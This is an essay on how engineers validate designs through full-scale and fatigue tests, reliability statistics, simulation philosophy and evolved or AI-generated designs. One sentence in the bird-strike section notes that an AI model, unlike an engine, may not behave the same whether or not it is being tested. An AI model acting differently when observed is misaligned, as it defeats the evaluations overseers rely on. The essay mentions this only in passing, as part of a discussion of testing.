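The test aircraft never flies. Boeing's *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995* describes how the company put the second 777 off the assembly line in a computer-controlled rig that applied half a million pounds of force to each wing, bending the wings up, down and unevenly. Engineers raise the load in steps. When Boeing tested a 787 wing box, the part of the wing that carries most of the load, it went up 10 per cent at a time to 130 per cent of limit load, then increased the load steadily until the box broke, according to the aviation news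 site FlightGlobal. A wing's moving parts must also work when the wing is bent, so Airbus operated an A380's spoilers and ailerons while holding the aircraft at limit load for about 45 minutes.

The 777 passed its test because its wings broke at 1.54 times limit load, above the required 1.5. In February 2006 an A380 wing fell short, breaking between its two engines at about 1.45. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) quotes Alain Garcia, then head of engineering at Airbus, as saying that the finite element model had already shown "no margin at ultimate load" because the company had been saving weight. The model had therefore overestimated the wing's strength by about 3 per cent.

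The 777's wing was 2.7 per cent stronger than the rule required. If Boeing's engineers had also aimed for exactly 1.5, their calculation was off by nearly as much as Airbus's, though in the safe direction. A wing that breaks at 1.54 passes whether its designers expected 1.5 or 1.7, so a pass alone is weak evidence for the model. Engineers learn more if they write down beforehand where and at what load the structure will break. After the 787 wing box test, Boeing said the box had failed where expected.

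Garcia told Flight International, in an article that preiffer (2006) copied to a forum, that the A380 result "shows the accuracy of the FEM", the finite element model. That is a fair comment on the model, since 3 per cent is a small error for such a large structure, but it does not excuse the design. If the average strength of a wing is exactly 1.5 times limit load and individual wings vary evenly around that average, half of them will fall short of 1.5.

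Airbus bolted strips onto some of the stringers, the long stiffeners inside the wing's skin, but did not break a second wing. *A380 modification because of the test results*, a forum copy of another Flight International report, says the change added 30 kilograms, including 14 kilograms of bolts. According to Kingsley-Jones, Airbus planned to build the extra thickness into the parts of later wings, and EASA approved the approach after reviewing the company's analysis of the break. In a statement quoted in the forum thread *A380 Wing Comes Off* (2006), Airbus said that the test wings were the first set it had built and that it had since refined the design. It would use the test to calibrate the model, and the model to prove the production wings. EASA certified the aircraft that December.

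Accepting the A380's strips without another test was reasonable. Airbus knew where the wing had broken, and it needed the model only for a few per cent more load on nearly the same wing. This was a much smaller extrapolation than the one engineers made for Columbia's foam. Some people on the forum were suspicious because the evidence now included the model that had overestimated the wing's strength. Their concern was fair, since calibrating a model does not validate it.

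Full-scale tests are most useful when they reveal a failure that nobody predicted. On the 787, layers of carbon fibre tore away from the skin where the wing joins the body. Aerospace Testing International reports that Boeing's models had not predicted it. The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test* describes another unexpected failure at 1.48 times limit load, when bending crushed the underside of the fuselage just behind the wing.

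### Cracks that take years to grow

A test rig can apply only a few of the many combinations of load that an aircraft meets. Engineers therefore compare the model with the test in those few cases and rely on the model for the others. A static test also shows only that the structure can carry the load once, and metal that passes may still crack after thousands of lighter loads.

Manufacturers run a separate fatigue test for this, in which hydraulic jacks repeat the loads of take-off, flight and landing for years. AIN's *EASA Requires A380 Structural Inspection for Cracking* (2013) reports that Airbus put an A380 through 47,500 simulated flights in 26 months, 2.5 times as many as it expected an A380 to make in 25 years. Boeing's ongoing test of a 777-9 had passed 63,000 simulated flights by July 2026, according to its *Bending the 777-9* (2026).

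The A380's fatigue test gave a useful warning when it produced cracks in the front spar, one of the beams that run along the wing. EASA's *AD 2012-0089R1* ordered inspections of that part on aircraft in service. But aircraft in service also cracked in other places. In 2012 inspectors found cracks in the brackets that join the wing's skin to its ribs, and Airbus had to repair the whole fleet. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2026-0119-E* of 22 June 2026 addressed cracks in the middle spar that could weaken the wing. It covered 16 A380s, five of which had to be inspected before their next flight.

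Gulf News' *Cracks in key wing-spar structure raise fresh safety concerns for A380 fleet* adds that the 16 aircraft have "the same production history". This suggests that the way Airbus built them may have contributed to the cracking. If so, bending tests on an aircraft built differently would not have revealed the problem.

### Is a chicken enough like a goose?

Every test stands in for real use, and someone has to judge whether the two are similar enough. In *Epistemological Chicken* (2009), the sociologist John Downer makes this argument using bird-strike tests of jet engines. He describes how engineers bolt an engine to an outdoor stand, run it at full climbing power and fire a dead four-pound bird into it from a cannon, or an eight-pound bird if the engine is very large. The engine may lose all its power, but it must not catch fire or throw fragments through its casing, and the operators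 must be able to shut it down. Engineers also fire a volley of eight birds of one and a half pounds and another of sixteen birds of three ounces, after which the engine must still deliver at least three-quarters of its power.

The rules specify the weight of the bird but not the species. Test engineers often use chickens, which are cheap, but engines rarely strike them in flight. A cormorant of the same weight is denser, so each fan blade has to cut through more mass. The birds in a test volley arrive one after another, unlike those in a flock. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, far more than the sixteen birds in a test volley. In January 2009, Canada geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, which came down in the Hudson River. Geese fly in flocks, but no test at the time used a volley of large birds.

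Even the result of a test can depend on such judgements. If an engine fails because two birds hit the same blade, the FAA may decide that the test was unrepresentative and allow another. Downer concludes that an unbridgeable "epistemic gap" separates any test from the world it represents. To show that a difference between the two does not matter, an engineer must know how the machine behaves in service, which is what the test was supposed to reveal.

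Engineers can answer that some differences between a test and real use deserve more doubt than others. Downer mentions that a blue engine differs slightly from a white one, but engineers know of no way that paint could affect how a blade breaks. They have studied bird density and know that it does matter. A standard bird also lets regulators compare engines fairly, and no single real bird would represent every species anyway. The engine at least responds to a bird the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which nobody can assume of an AI model.

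The best way to check a physical test is to compare it with what happens in service. A working group of the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, did this for engine bird strikes (AIA, 2025). It used fleet data to work out how often engines ingest birds and how often one or both engines then lose power, and compared these rates with safety goals. If engines that pass the test lose power too often in service, regulators can make the test harder.

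This is a good answer for engines that resemble those already flying. But much of Downer's point still holds, because the evidence that the test is realistic comes from engines already in service, and a new design has no service record. Downer accepts that the FAA has good reasons for most of its choices and that air travel is extremely safe.

### Three billion hours

Aviation rules require that some failures, those likely to destroy an aircraft, happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

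e^(−λT)

To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a failure-free test so long that a system with a rate of λ would have had only a 5 per cent chance of surviving it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05
T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the required test time T is about 3 billion hours. One unit running continuously would take about 340,000 years to complete the test, and a thousand units would take 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. The rule of 59 runs follows the same reasoning, but with a much higher acceptable failure rate of 5 per cent.

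In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. They calculated that testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

They also considered whether engineers could shorten this by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

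Testing faster than real time helps only some systems. If a system has to respond once a day, and each trial takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A digital flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so it gains nothing. Butler and Finelli wrote before computers were cheap enough to run huge numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that this has removed much of the old limit on test length, but they point out that other doubts then become more important. The program that checks the results may accept a wrong one, or the simulated surroundings may be wrong. If the simulator leaves out geese, for example, even a billion simulated hours provide little evidence of safety.

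### How aviation reaches such rates anyway

Aircraft do better than anyone could prove by testing them beforehand, partly because designers use redundancy. Suppose a computer fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that engineers can measure. If a second, independent computer can take over, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in 10 billion. Independence does nearly all the work here. If just 1 per cent of failures have a cause that affects both computers, they fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. The geese that hit Flight 1549 were such a common cause. Two copies of a program also share every bug, and Butler and Finelli argue that even separately written versions cannot be assumed to fail independently. Showing it by experiment would take as much testing as showing the billion-hour rate itself.

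Manufacturers also change their designs gradually. A new airliner's structure, engines and controls are usually much like those of aircraft that have already flown millions of hours, so most of its possible failures have had time to appear. When something goes wrong, investigators look for the cause and regulators order changes to every aircraft that may have the same problem. EASA did this for the cracks in the A380's wings before any wing failed in flight.

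Operating experience rarely proves that a failure rate is as low as the target of one in a billion hours. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, report that the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, or 124 million hours at two hours each. If a certain failure had never occurred in that time, engineers could be 95 per cent confident only that its rate was below about one in 41 million hours, which is 24 times the target.

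Rushby and colleagues offer an explanation of why certifying a new aircraft can be reasonable anyway. Let p be the probability that its software has no fault that could cause a disaster, and let q be the chance of failure on each flight if it does have one. Then

chance of n flights without failure = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second part shrinks as flights accumulate, but the first does not. If careful development and review justify 99 per cent confidence that there is no such fault, the chance of an entire service life without failure is at least 99 per cent, however many flights that involves. This is a very different claim from a failure rate of one in a billion, and supporting it does not require a 340,000-year test.

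Test flights reduce the remaining risk. Suppose the confidence is only 90 per cent, and the aircraft has made 1,000 flights without failure. Even with the least favourable value of q, the chance of no failure is about 97 per cent over the next 1,000 flights, about 93 per cent over the next 10,000, and barely above 90 per cent over the next 100 million. But regulators at first need confidence only in a small fleet for, say, six months. If nothing fails, those flights become evidence for a larger fleet over the next six months. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping.

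The weak point is p. Their 2014 paper proposes asking certifiers what value they would give it and checking how many certified systems later failed. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini had complained that nobody collected evidence on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such records, a figure of 99 per cent may look like a measurement, but it is someone's judgement.

Downer gives service experience an even larger role in a later book, *Rational Accidents*. He argues that some accidents happen because people were wrong about the machine, even though they reasoned sensibly from the best tests and theories of the time. He concludes that tests and calculations cannot establish extreme reliability in advance. Airliners became extremely reliable because their makers built many similar aircraft, learned from decades of crashes and avoided radical changes. Nuclear reactors are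 too few and too varied for their makers to learn in the same way, so he considers claims of similar reliability for them unjustified.

He is right that no test before service could have demonstrated the safety record of airliners, but he understates what tests and calculations contribute. The 787's wings and fuselage were made mostly of carbon fibre, so Boeing could not rely on decades of similar airliners. By its own count, it ran more than 100,000 smaller tests as well as those on the full airframe, and it found the weak joint before any passenger boarded. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea of one fixed limit to what engineers can know before service. The limit depends on the system, and engineers can make much stronger claims about a simple system they can test exhaustively than about air traffic control.

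Small changes can also be unsafe. Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of one of the world's most flown airliners, but its new flight control software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Engineers again have to judge whether the changed design resembles the old one closely enough for past experience to apply.

### A design with no relatives

For a wholly new kind of design, neither a relative's service record nor any affordable test can support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. In a 2025 talk, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gave a simple sum for the risk on a newly certified airliner. Suppose that 90 per cent of new models are as safe as their makers claim, with at most one accident in 10 million flights, but 10 per cent are much worse, with one in 100. For a passenger who does not know which kind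 this is, the risk per flight is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong, so refining the first figure from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ would make no difference.

A modest second claim helps if it holds even when the main analysis fails. If engineers can show by other means, such as a physical test, that the accident rate is at worst one in 10,000, the total risk falls to about one in 100,000. Careful early service can also help. By Strigini's figures, 1,000 flights without an accident would cut the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 7 million, because a model that crashed once in 100 flights would almost certainly have crashed by then. But if the bad models crashed only once in 100,000 flights, engineers would learn almost nothing from the same 1,000 flights.

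This is a reason to introduce a new design in small numbers, monitor it closely, and expand its use only as its service record grows. Researchers have worked out such schemes for self-driving cars, which also lack a long service record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one in which each stage of deployment is limited to what the evidence so far supports. The first users still carry more risk than later ones. Littlewood and Strigini think society should decide openly whether to accept this, instead of letting engineers claim more than the evidence shows.

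The record also loses value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's past performance should count in a new setting, assuming 90 per cent confidence that the car is no worse in the new setting. With 200 safe trials in the new setting and none in the old, confidence that the car meets its target is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 safe trials from the old setting raises it to 89.9 per cent. Further trials in the old setting add almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about whether the old results apply to the new setting.

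## Is checking enough, or must someone also understand the design?

Good results in one setting may not carry over to another, and an engineer who understands why a design works can better judge whether they will. That is one reason to want someone to understand a design as well as check it. But engineers have long built good machines from test results they could not fully explain.

### Good propellers from incomplete theory

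In 1916 William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University began testing model propellers in a wind tunnel for the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. Aircraft designers needed to know which propeller would suit a given engine and speed, and no theory could predict this accurately enough. Durand and Lesley made 48 models that differed systematically in features such as blade width, cross-section and pitch, which is how far a propeller would advance in one turn if air were solid. They measured how each one performed, and designers could then look up the shape they needed.

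The results were useful because a small model can stand in for a large propeller. For a given shape, the efficiency (the share of the engine's power that pushes the aircraft forward) depends mainly on one number:

V / (nD)

V is the flight speed, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter. A one-metre model turning 40 times a second in a wind of 24 metres per second has a V/nD of 0.6. So does a three-metre propeller turning 30 times a second at 54 metres per second, and the two should be about equally efficient. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) later checked the model results against propellers of similar shape on a flying aircraft.

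Walter Vincenti, a Stanford aeronautical engineer and historian, made these tests famous in a 1979 article, which Stanford Libraries' *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* lists alongside the 1926 report. He argued that engineers can work without a theory by varying a design's parameters one by one. According to the Society for the History of Technology, he used this and other cases, including a Victorian railway bridge, to distinguish engineering knowledge from scientific theory.

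Some of the explanation came after the data. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* uses the published measurements to look for the mechanism. It plots the speed of the air behind the propeller against the speed of the blade tips, both as multiples of the flight speed. In normal flight the points lie on a straight line, and its slope depends mainly on blade width.

But Durand and Lesley had some theory to start from. Blake Corson, of the Langley Aeronautical Laboratory, points out that simple propeller theories from 1865 and 1878 agreed remarkably well with experience. Durand and Lesley also needed some physics to know which quantities mattered and that V/(nD) was the number to plot, though they did not need to know why one blade outperformed another.

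### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Philosophers have turned the case for checking into a general theory called computational reliabilism. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) accept that simulations are epistemically opaque, with far too many steps for a person to inspect. They argue that people may still believe the results if the process that produced them is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. The theory adapts an idea of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who gave the example of an espresso machine. One good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next will be good too, even if the customer doesn't know how the machine works, whereas one good cup from a bad machine may be luck.

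Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability:

1. Verification and validation. They consider these methods among the strongest, because they depend on mathematics and measurement.
2. Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and look for results that all of them share.
3. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which shows which techniques have worked and which have failed.
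4. Expert knowledge. This is weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic, but it counts for more in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

Durán and Formanek's example of robustness is a pair of influenza models for Italy, one simulating individual people and the other simulating whole local populations. The models predicted nearly the same peak date for the epidemic, though the second had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population catching the disease. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the researchers had given both models the same starting conditions. If those were wrong, the models could agree on the wrong date, just as the flow programs in the aircraft workshops could agree on the wrong lift.

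Under Goldman's theory, the customer does not have to show that the espresso machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this of researchers, who must be able to say why they trust a particular check. That check may depend on another, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. At Sleipner A, the engineers relied on software to identify the critical places to check by hand, and the software's errors caused it to miss the walls that failed.

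A high score is also not enough. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained on about 1,850 identity photographs, some of which showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. Given one photograph of such a person and one of someone else, the network ranked the pair correctly about 95 per cent of the time. Durán denies that this justifies calling anyone a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that are not visible in a face. That is surely right, but the verdict depends on Durán's knowledge of what crime is. The newer version of the theory makes room for such knowledge by including an algorithm's fit with established science as a criterion, so it no longer relies on performance checks alone.

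Durán also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, reportedly did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

### Tested by millions, or written for one user

Physicists use library routines every day without reading them. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, argues that not knowing how a tool works does no harm if a whole community has tested it. A standard routine for solving equations has published algorithms, decades of testing and millions of users, who would probably have noticed a systematic error.

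A simulation that an AI agent has just written for one student is equally opaque, but it has what Engelhardt calls "a population of one". Nobody else has run it, so the student must do all the checking that the users of a library would share. A wrong trajectory also looks as smooth on a plot as a right one. Engelhardt concludes that people can safely delegate a task only if they can still validate the result. Someone who asks an AI for a to-do list app can see whether it works by using it, but running a simulation of colliding molecules doesn't show whether it is correct, so the user has to know which checks to ask for, such as whether the total energy stays constant.

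Engelhardt teaches physics and bases this argument on teaching practice, not an experiment. According to the paper, there are no controlled studies yet of students who learn computational physics through AI agents. It cites interviews with nineteen undergraduates, in which the productive ones gave the AI small steps and checked constantly, while others built up false beliefs about their own models. Experiments on AI-written simulations can test the claim more directly.

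The distinction is useful, but most engineering calculations fall on both sides of it. The analysts of Sleipner A used one of the world's best-tested programs to solve a model they had built for that platform alone, and the model was wrong. Engineers have always had to check the new part of the work, and when an AI also writes the solver, they have to check that too. An agent that calls an established library instead of writing its own routines therefore leaves its user with less to check.

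### What an explanation adds

One of the best arguments for understanding comes from Vincenti's own research. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) recalls testing wings between 1946 and 1948 in one of the first large supersonic wind tunnels in the United States. Two were triangular, with a ridge across the wing where it was thickest. A new theory, which ignored friction, predicted less drag with the ridge near the front than with it in the middle. In the tunnel, the wing with the forward ridge had more drag.

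An engineer who relied only on checks could have recorded the result and chosen the second wing. Vincenti's team wanted to know why the theory had failed, and suspected friction. The thin layer of air next to a wing can flow smoothly or break up into eddies, which cause much more friction. To see where each kind of flow occurred, they coated the wings with a liquid, mostly glycerin, that dries faster where the air forms eddies. After running the tunnel, they dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck where the surface was still wet. The air had flowed smoothly over about three-quarters of the wing with the central ridge, but only about a quarter of the other.

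They could also explain the difference. Airflow tends to stay smooth where pressure falls along its path and to become turbulent where pressure rises. Moving the ridge forward reduced one kind of drag, but it also enlarged the area of rising pressure behind the ridge, which increased the other kind.

This explanation helps with designs that nobody has tested. Suppose a wing is so rough that the air is turbulent everywhere. Friction would then be about the same for both shapes, and the forward ridge should have less drag. An engineer relying only on the two drag measurements would choose the wrong shape.

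Philosophers of simulation make similar points about diagnosis. Alvarado (2024) argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that people cannot judge an artefact's reliability entirely from outside, and counts opacity about errors as a separate problem. Someone who knows that a program is right 99 per cent of the time may still not know which results are wrong or what they have in common. Humphreys adds that a single grave error, such as identifying an innocent person as a murderer, may be a reason to stop calling a program reliable even if it hardly changes the program's average accuracy.

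Engelhardt, too, thinks a person has to choose the checks, because it would be circular to let the AI decide what counts as evidence of its own correctness. The same person has to answer for the result and cannot justify it by saying "The AI said so."

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that reliability is a property of the person and the program together, and that it has to be higher when more is at stake. They consider a police officer who steers a robot through a suspected bomb laboratory and reads a radiation map on a screen. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead if the laboratory is contaminated in some other way, and gamma rays can mask alpha and beta radiation. An officer who knows these limits will draw safer conclusions from the map than one who does not.

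They do not expect the officer to understand the robot's code. Most users will have to depend on certifiers, who need a description of the system's main parts, the developers' design choices and the problems they foresee. This seems the right level of understanding to require. No single engineer can vouch for every part of a jet engine, but the people who approve one can be held responsible for knowing what others checked and where the limits are. But Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that accounts such as Durán and Formanek's do not fit easily with the way scientists trust one another, because a scientist can blame a colleague for a careless result but cannot sensibly blame a program.

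People can also be wrong about what they think they understand. The theory Vincenti tested gave a clear reason to move the ridge forward. The engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia had a plausible reason to think that foam would do less harm than ice. In both cases a test showed that the reasoning was wrong, but the Columbia test came after the crew had died.

### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

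Some critics doubt that checks can verify or validate a model at all. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that this is impossible for models of natural systems. They had in mind groundwater models, including those meant to show that nuclear waste would stay safely buried at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

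A mathematical proof is a closed system, because everything it depends on is in the definitions. A groundwater model is an open system, because it depends on how easily water passes through the rock at every point, which geologists can measure in only a few places. Drilling enough holes to measure it everywhere would change the rock. If the model's predictions don't match observations, its makers may not be able to tell which of their many assumptions is wrong. Even if the predictions do match, a different model might have matched as well, or two errors might have cancelled.

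Concluding that a model is true because its predictions came true is also a logical fallacy. Someone who promises to stay at home if it rains may also stay at home on a sunny day, so finding them at home does not show that it is raining. Oreskes and colleagues argue that a successful prediction only makes a model more probable. They also cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists later checked a groundwater model's predictions. None of the models had predicted accurately, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed unexpectedly.

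The usual reply is that validation, as engineers define it, means showing that a model is accurate enough for a stated purpose, not proving it true. The hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues wrote in 1992 that they did not want certainty and would settle for "engineering confidence". Oreskes and colleagues praised their honesty but disputed the general argument. They replied that if the purpose is to comply with a regulation, someone still has to ask whether the regulation is adequate. They also asked who decides what is acceptable if modellers may relax the target until the model can meet it. *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models* (Oreskes, 1998) links the demand for validated models to regulators who want scientists to vouch for their predictions. The dispute spread to other fields, and Rykiel (1996) found ecologists calling validation essential in some papers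 and impossible in others.

The reply works for the jet engine bracket because its purpose is clear, the loads are known, and engineers can pull on as many copies as they like. It works much less well for buried waste, which has to stay isolated for thousands of years while the climate and the rock change. The bracket is easier because engineers can test it under its operating conditions. The logical argument does not explain this difference, since by the reasoning of Oreskes and colleagues no general claim about the physical world is ever certain, including claims about titanium.

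### When the conditions change

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about designs that will be used outside the conditions in which engineers have checked them. Durán and Formanek claim only that a process that is reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one. The failed groundwater models had mostly matched past data and went wrong later. Engineers can do without an explanation of why a design works if it will be used only in the conditions they have checked. Outside those conditions, the checks no longer show how large the errors are.

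It can be hard to tell when a design has left the tested range. The one-metre model and the three-metre propeller described earlier have the same V/(nD), so by that measure the large one is well inside it. But the tips of the model move through the air at about 128 metres per second, while those of the full-sized propeller move at about 288, roughly 85 per cent of the speed of sound. At such speeds shock waves can form on the blades and waste power. An engineer who did not know that the speed of sound mattered would see no reason to distrust the chart.

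New combinations of models cause similar trouble. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) examines simulations that car makers assemble from several smaller models, some from suppliers. Each model may be accurate enough by itself, but small errors can add up to an unacceptable one in the whole simulation.

So even people who rely on checks need some understanding, though much less than a full explanation of the design. An engineer can approve an optimised bracket without knowing why one strut curves. But someone has to know that heat, vibration and the way the part was printed can affect its strength, or the tests may leave them out.

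If conditions change, engineers can often repeat the tests, which is usually safer than relying on an explanation. If a bolt hole moves by a centimetre, they can rerun the analysis and load-test a new bracket. They could not do this for Columbia's wing while it was in orbit, or for waste that has to stay buried for thousands of years. In such cases they have to rely on their understanding of the physics, and they may not find out in time if it is wrong.

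## What changes when an optimiser or an AI produces the design?

An engineer who draws a bracket has a reason for each strut, and those reasons help engineers decide what to test. An automatic search produces a design with a score but often no reasons. The search has also tried thousands of alternatives, so a good score is weaker evidence of a good design than it would be if only one design had been scored.

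### A circuit tuned to one chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex designed an electronic circuit with a genetic algorithm, a kind of search loosely modelled on natural selection. The circuit ran on a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and wiring a computer can rewrite. It had to tell a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz by giving a steady 0 volts for one and a steady 5 volts for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 cells and no clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones vary about 100,000 times more slowly, and many people thought the task impossible. The search went as follows:

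1. Start with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string sets the functions and wiring of all 100 cells.
2. Load each string onto the chip, play ten half-second tones and measure the output. The score rises with the difference between the average voltages for the two tones.
3. Keep the best string. Make 49 new ones by combining high-scoring strings and flipping a few bits at random.
4. Go back to the second step.

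After 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Thompson then fixed cells at a constant value to find which ones the circuit needed, and found that only 32 were necessary. A few of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when they were fixed. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

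During the search, the chip stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C. The circuit worked perfectly over that range, but at 43 °C and at 23.5 °C its output briefly jumped to the wrong voltage. When Thompson moved the design to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. The design also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

The loss was much milder than people often suggest when they retell this story and say the circuit was useless on any chip but its own. Another design from the final population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new corner, and 100 more rounds restored full performance there. Still, no manufacturer could sell a part that behaves differently on supposedly identical chips.

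Thompson used no simulator, so a modelling error could not explain the circuit's score. The search ran about 250,000 physical tests, but all used the same corner of one chip at nearly the same temperature, so they provided no evidence about other chips or temperatures.

Thompson and a colleague later probed the circuit and found that it is completely inactive while the input voltage is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse its output correctly shows how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could do this. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They did work out that the unconnected cells matter because they lie on or beside wires whose delays are critical.

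They also examined whether the circuit could suddenly go wrong after months of normal operation, which any buyer would want to know. The whole circuit returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, so it is very unlikely to drift slowly into erratic behaviour. They could give this assurance without knowing how the circuit measures time, so a partial explanation can be enough to address a particular concern.

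In a similar experiment at Sussex, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell searched for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself. Some of the winning circuits were radio receivers that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. Their scores were correct, since the output did oscillate, but the circuits would have stopped working in a room without computers. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) adds that later analysis often could not explain even the circuits that worked as intended.

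### An antenna that nobody needed to explain

NASA's three Space Technology 5 satellites, launched on 22 March 2006, carried antennas that look like badly bent paper clips. No rule of thumb explains why each bend is where it is. But engineers can calculate the radio waves any bent wire sends out, because the equations are well known and programs solve them quickly.

*Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes the two genetic algorithms the designers used. One evolved a tree of instructions for building the antenna, and the other evolved a list of numbers describing it. Nearby metal changes how an antenna performs, so, according to NASA, the software designed each antenna as if it were already bolted to the spacecraft.

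Engineers then built the best antenna from each algorithm and measured it. Both outperformed the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) report that laboratory results agreed well with simulation. The antennas then went through the same flight-qualification testing as a hand-designed antenna would have.

During those tests the planned orbit changed, and with it the requirements for the antenna. The team changed little except how the algorithms scored each design. Tech Briefs reports that two new antennas were prototyped and tested within a month, and that one of them flew. A score reflects the requirements somebody has written down, so a design that was excellent for the first orbit could be unsuitable for the second.

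The unexplained shape did no harm here because the simulator was accurate and included the antenna's surroundings, and because engineers measured the result. Hornby, Globus and colleagues expect the method to work elsewhere, but only where simulators are fast and accurate enough.

### Chips designed with a learned substitute for simulation

Wireless chips contain small patterns of metal that guide high-frequency signals between parts of the circuit. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a paper by a Princeton group, explains that a designer usually starts from a familiar pattern and adjusts its dimensions. The group instead divides the surface into pixels, each either metal or empty. Even a 16 by 16 grid allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷.

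Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, designed radio-frequency and sub-terahertz structures in minutes, together with the circuits around them. A full electromagnetic simulation takes too long to run on more than a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, so the group trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict how much of a signal entering at one point comes out at each of the others. A search then used these predictions to find a promising pattern.

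The patterns look random, and Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the group, has said that people cannot really understand them. This is partly intentional. In a related paper on antennas, *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta set out to find non-intuitive designs that might outperform the usual templates.

The group checks a chosen design with a full simulation and then measures the manufactured chip. Amplifiers designed this way have worked over a wide range of frequencies. Sengupta has warned that the AI still proposes some arrangements that do not work, which people have to correct. Measuring the chip is a strong check because engineers can test it with the kind of signal it will carry in use. But as with Thompson's circuit, they would have to measure several chips at several temperatures to know how much performance varies.

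### Rocket engines from written rules

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with a program called Noyron, which contains physical formulas, manufacturing rules and engineering logic. The user specifies the thrust and other requirements, and Noyron produces a complete engine design ready for 3D printing. *This AI can think like an engineer*, an article in Fast Company Middle East, reports LEAP 71 co-founder Lin Kayser as saying that Noyron uses machine learning. But Kayser told 3D ADEPT, a 3D-printing magazine, that the program is deterministic and built from algorithms, physics and logic.

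Either way, the same specification always gives the same engine, and engineers can see the reason for each choice. That makes Noyron's designs easier to review than the Princeton patterns. They can still be wrong, since a mistake in the formula for heat flow would affect every engine in the same way. Kayser accepted this when he told Fast Company Middle East, "Until you test it, it's all theory."

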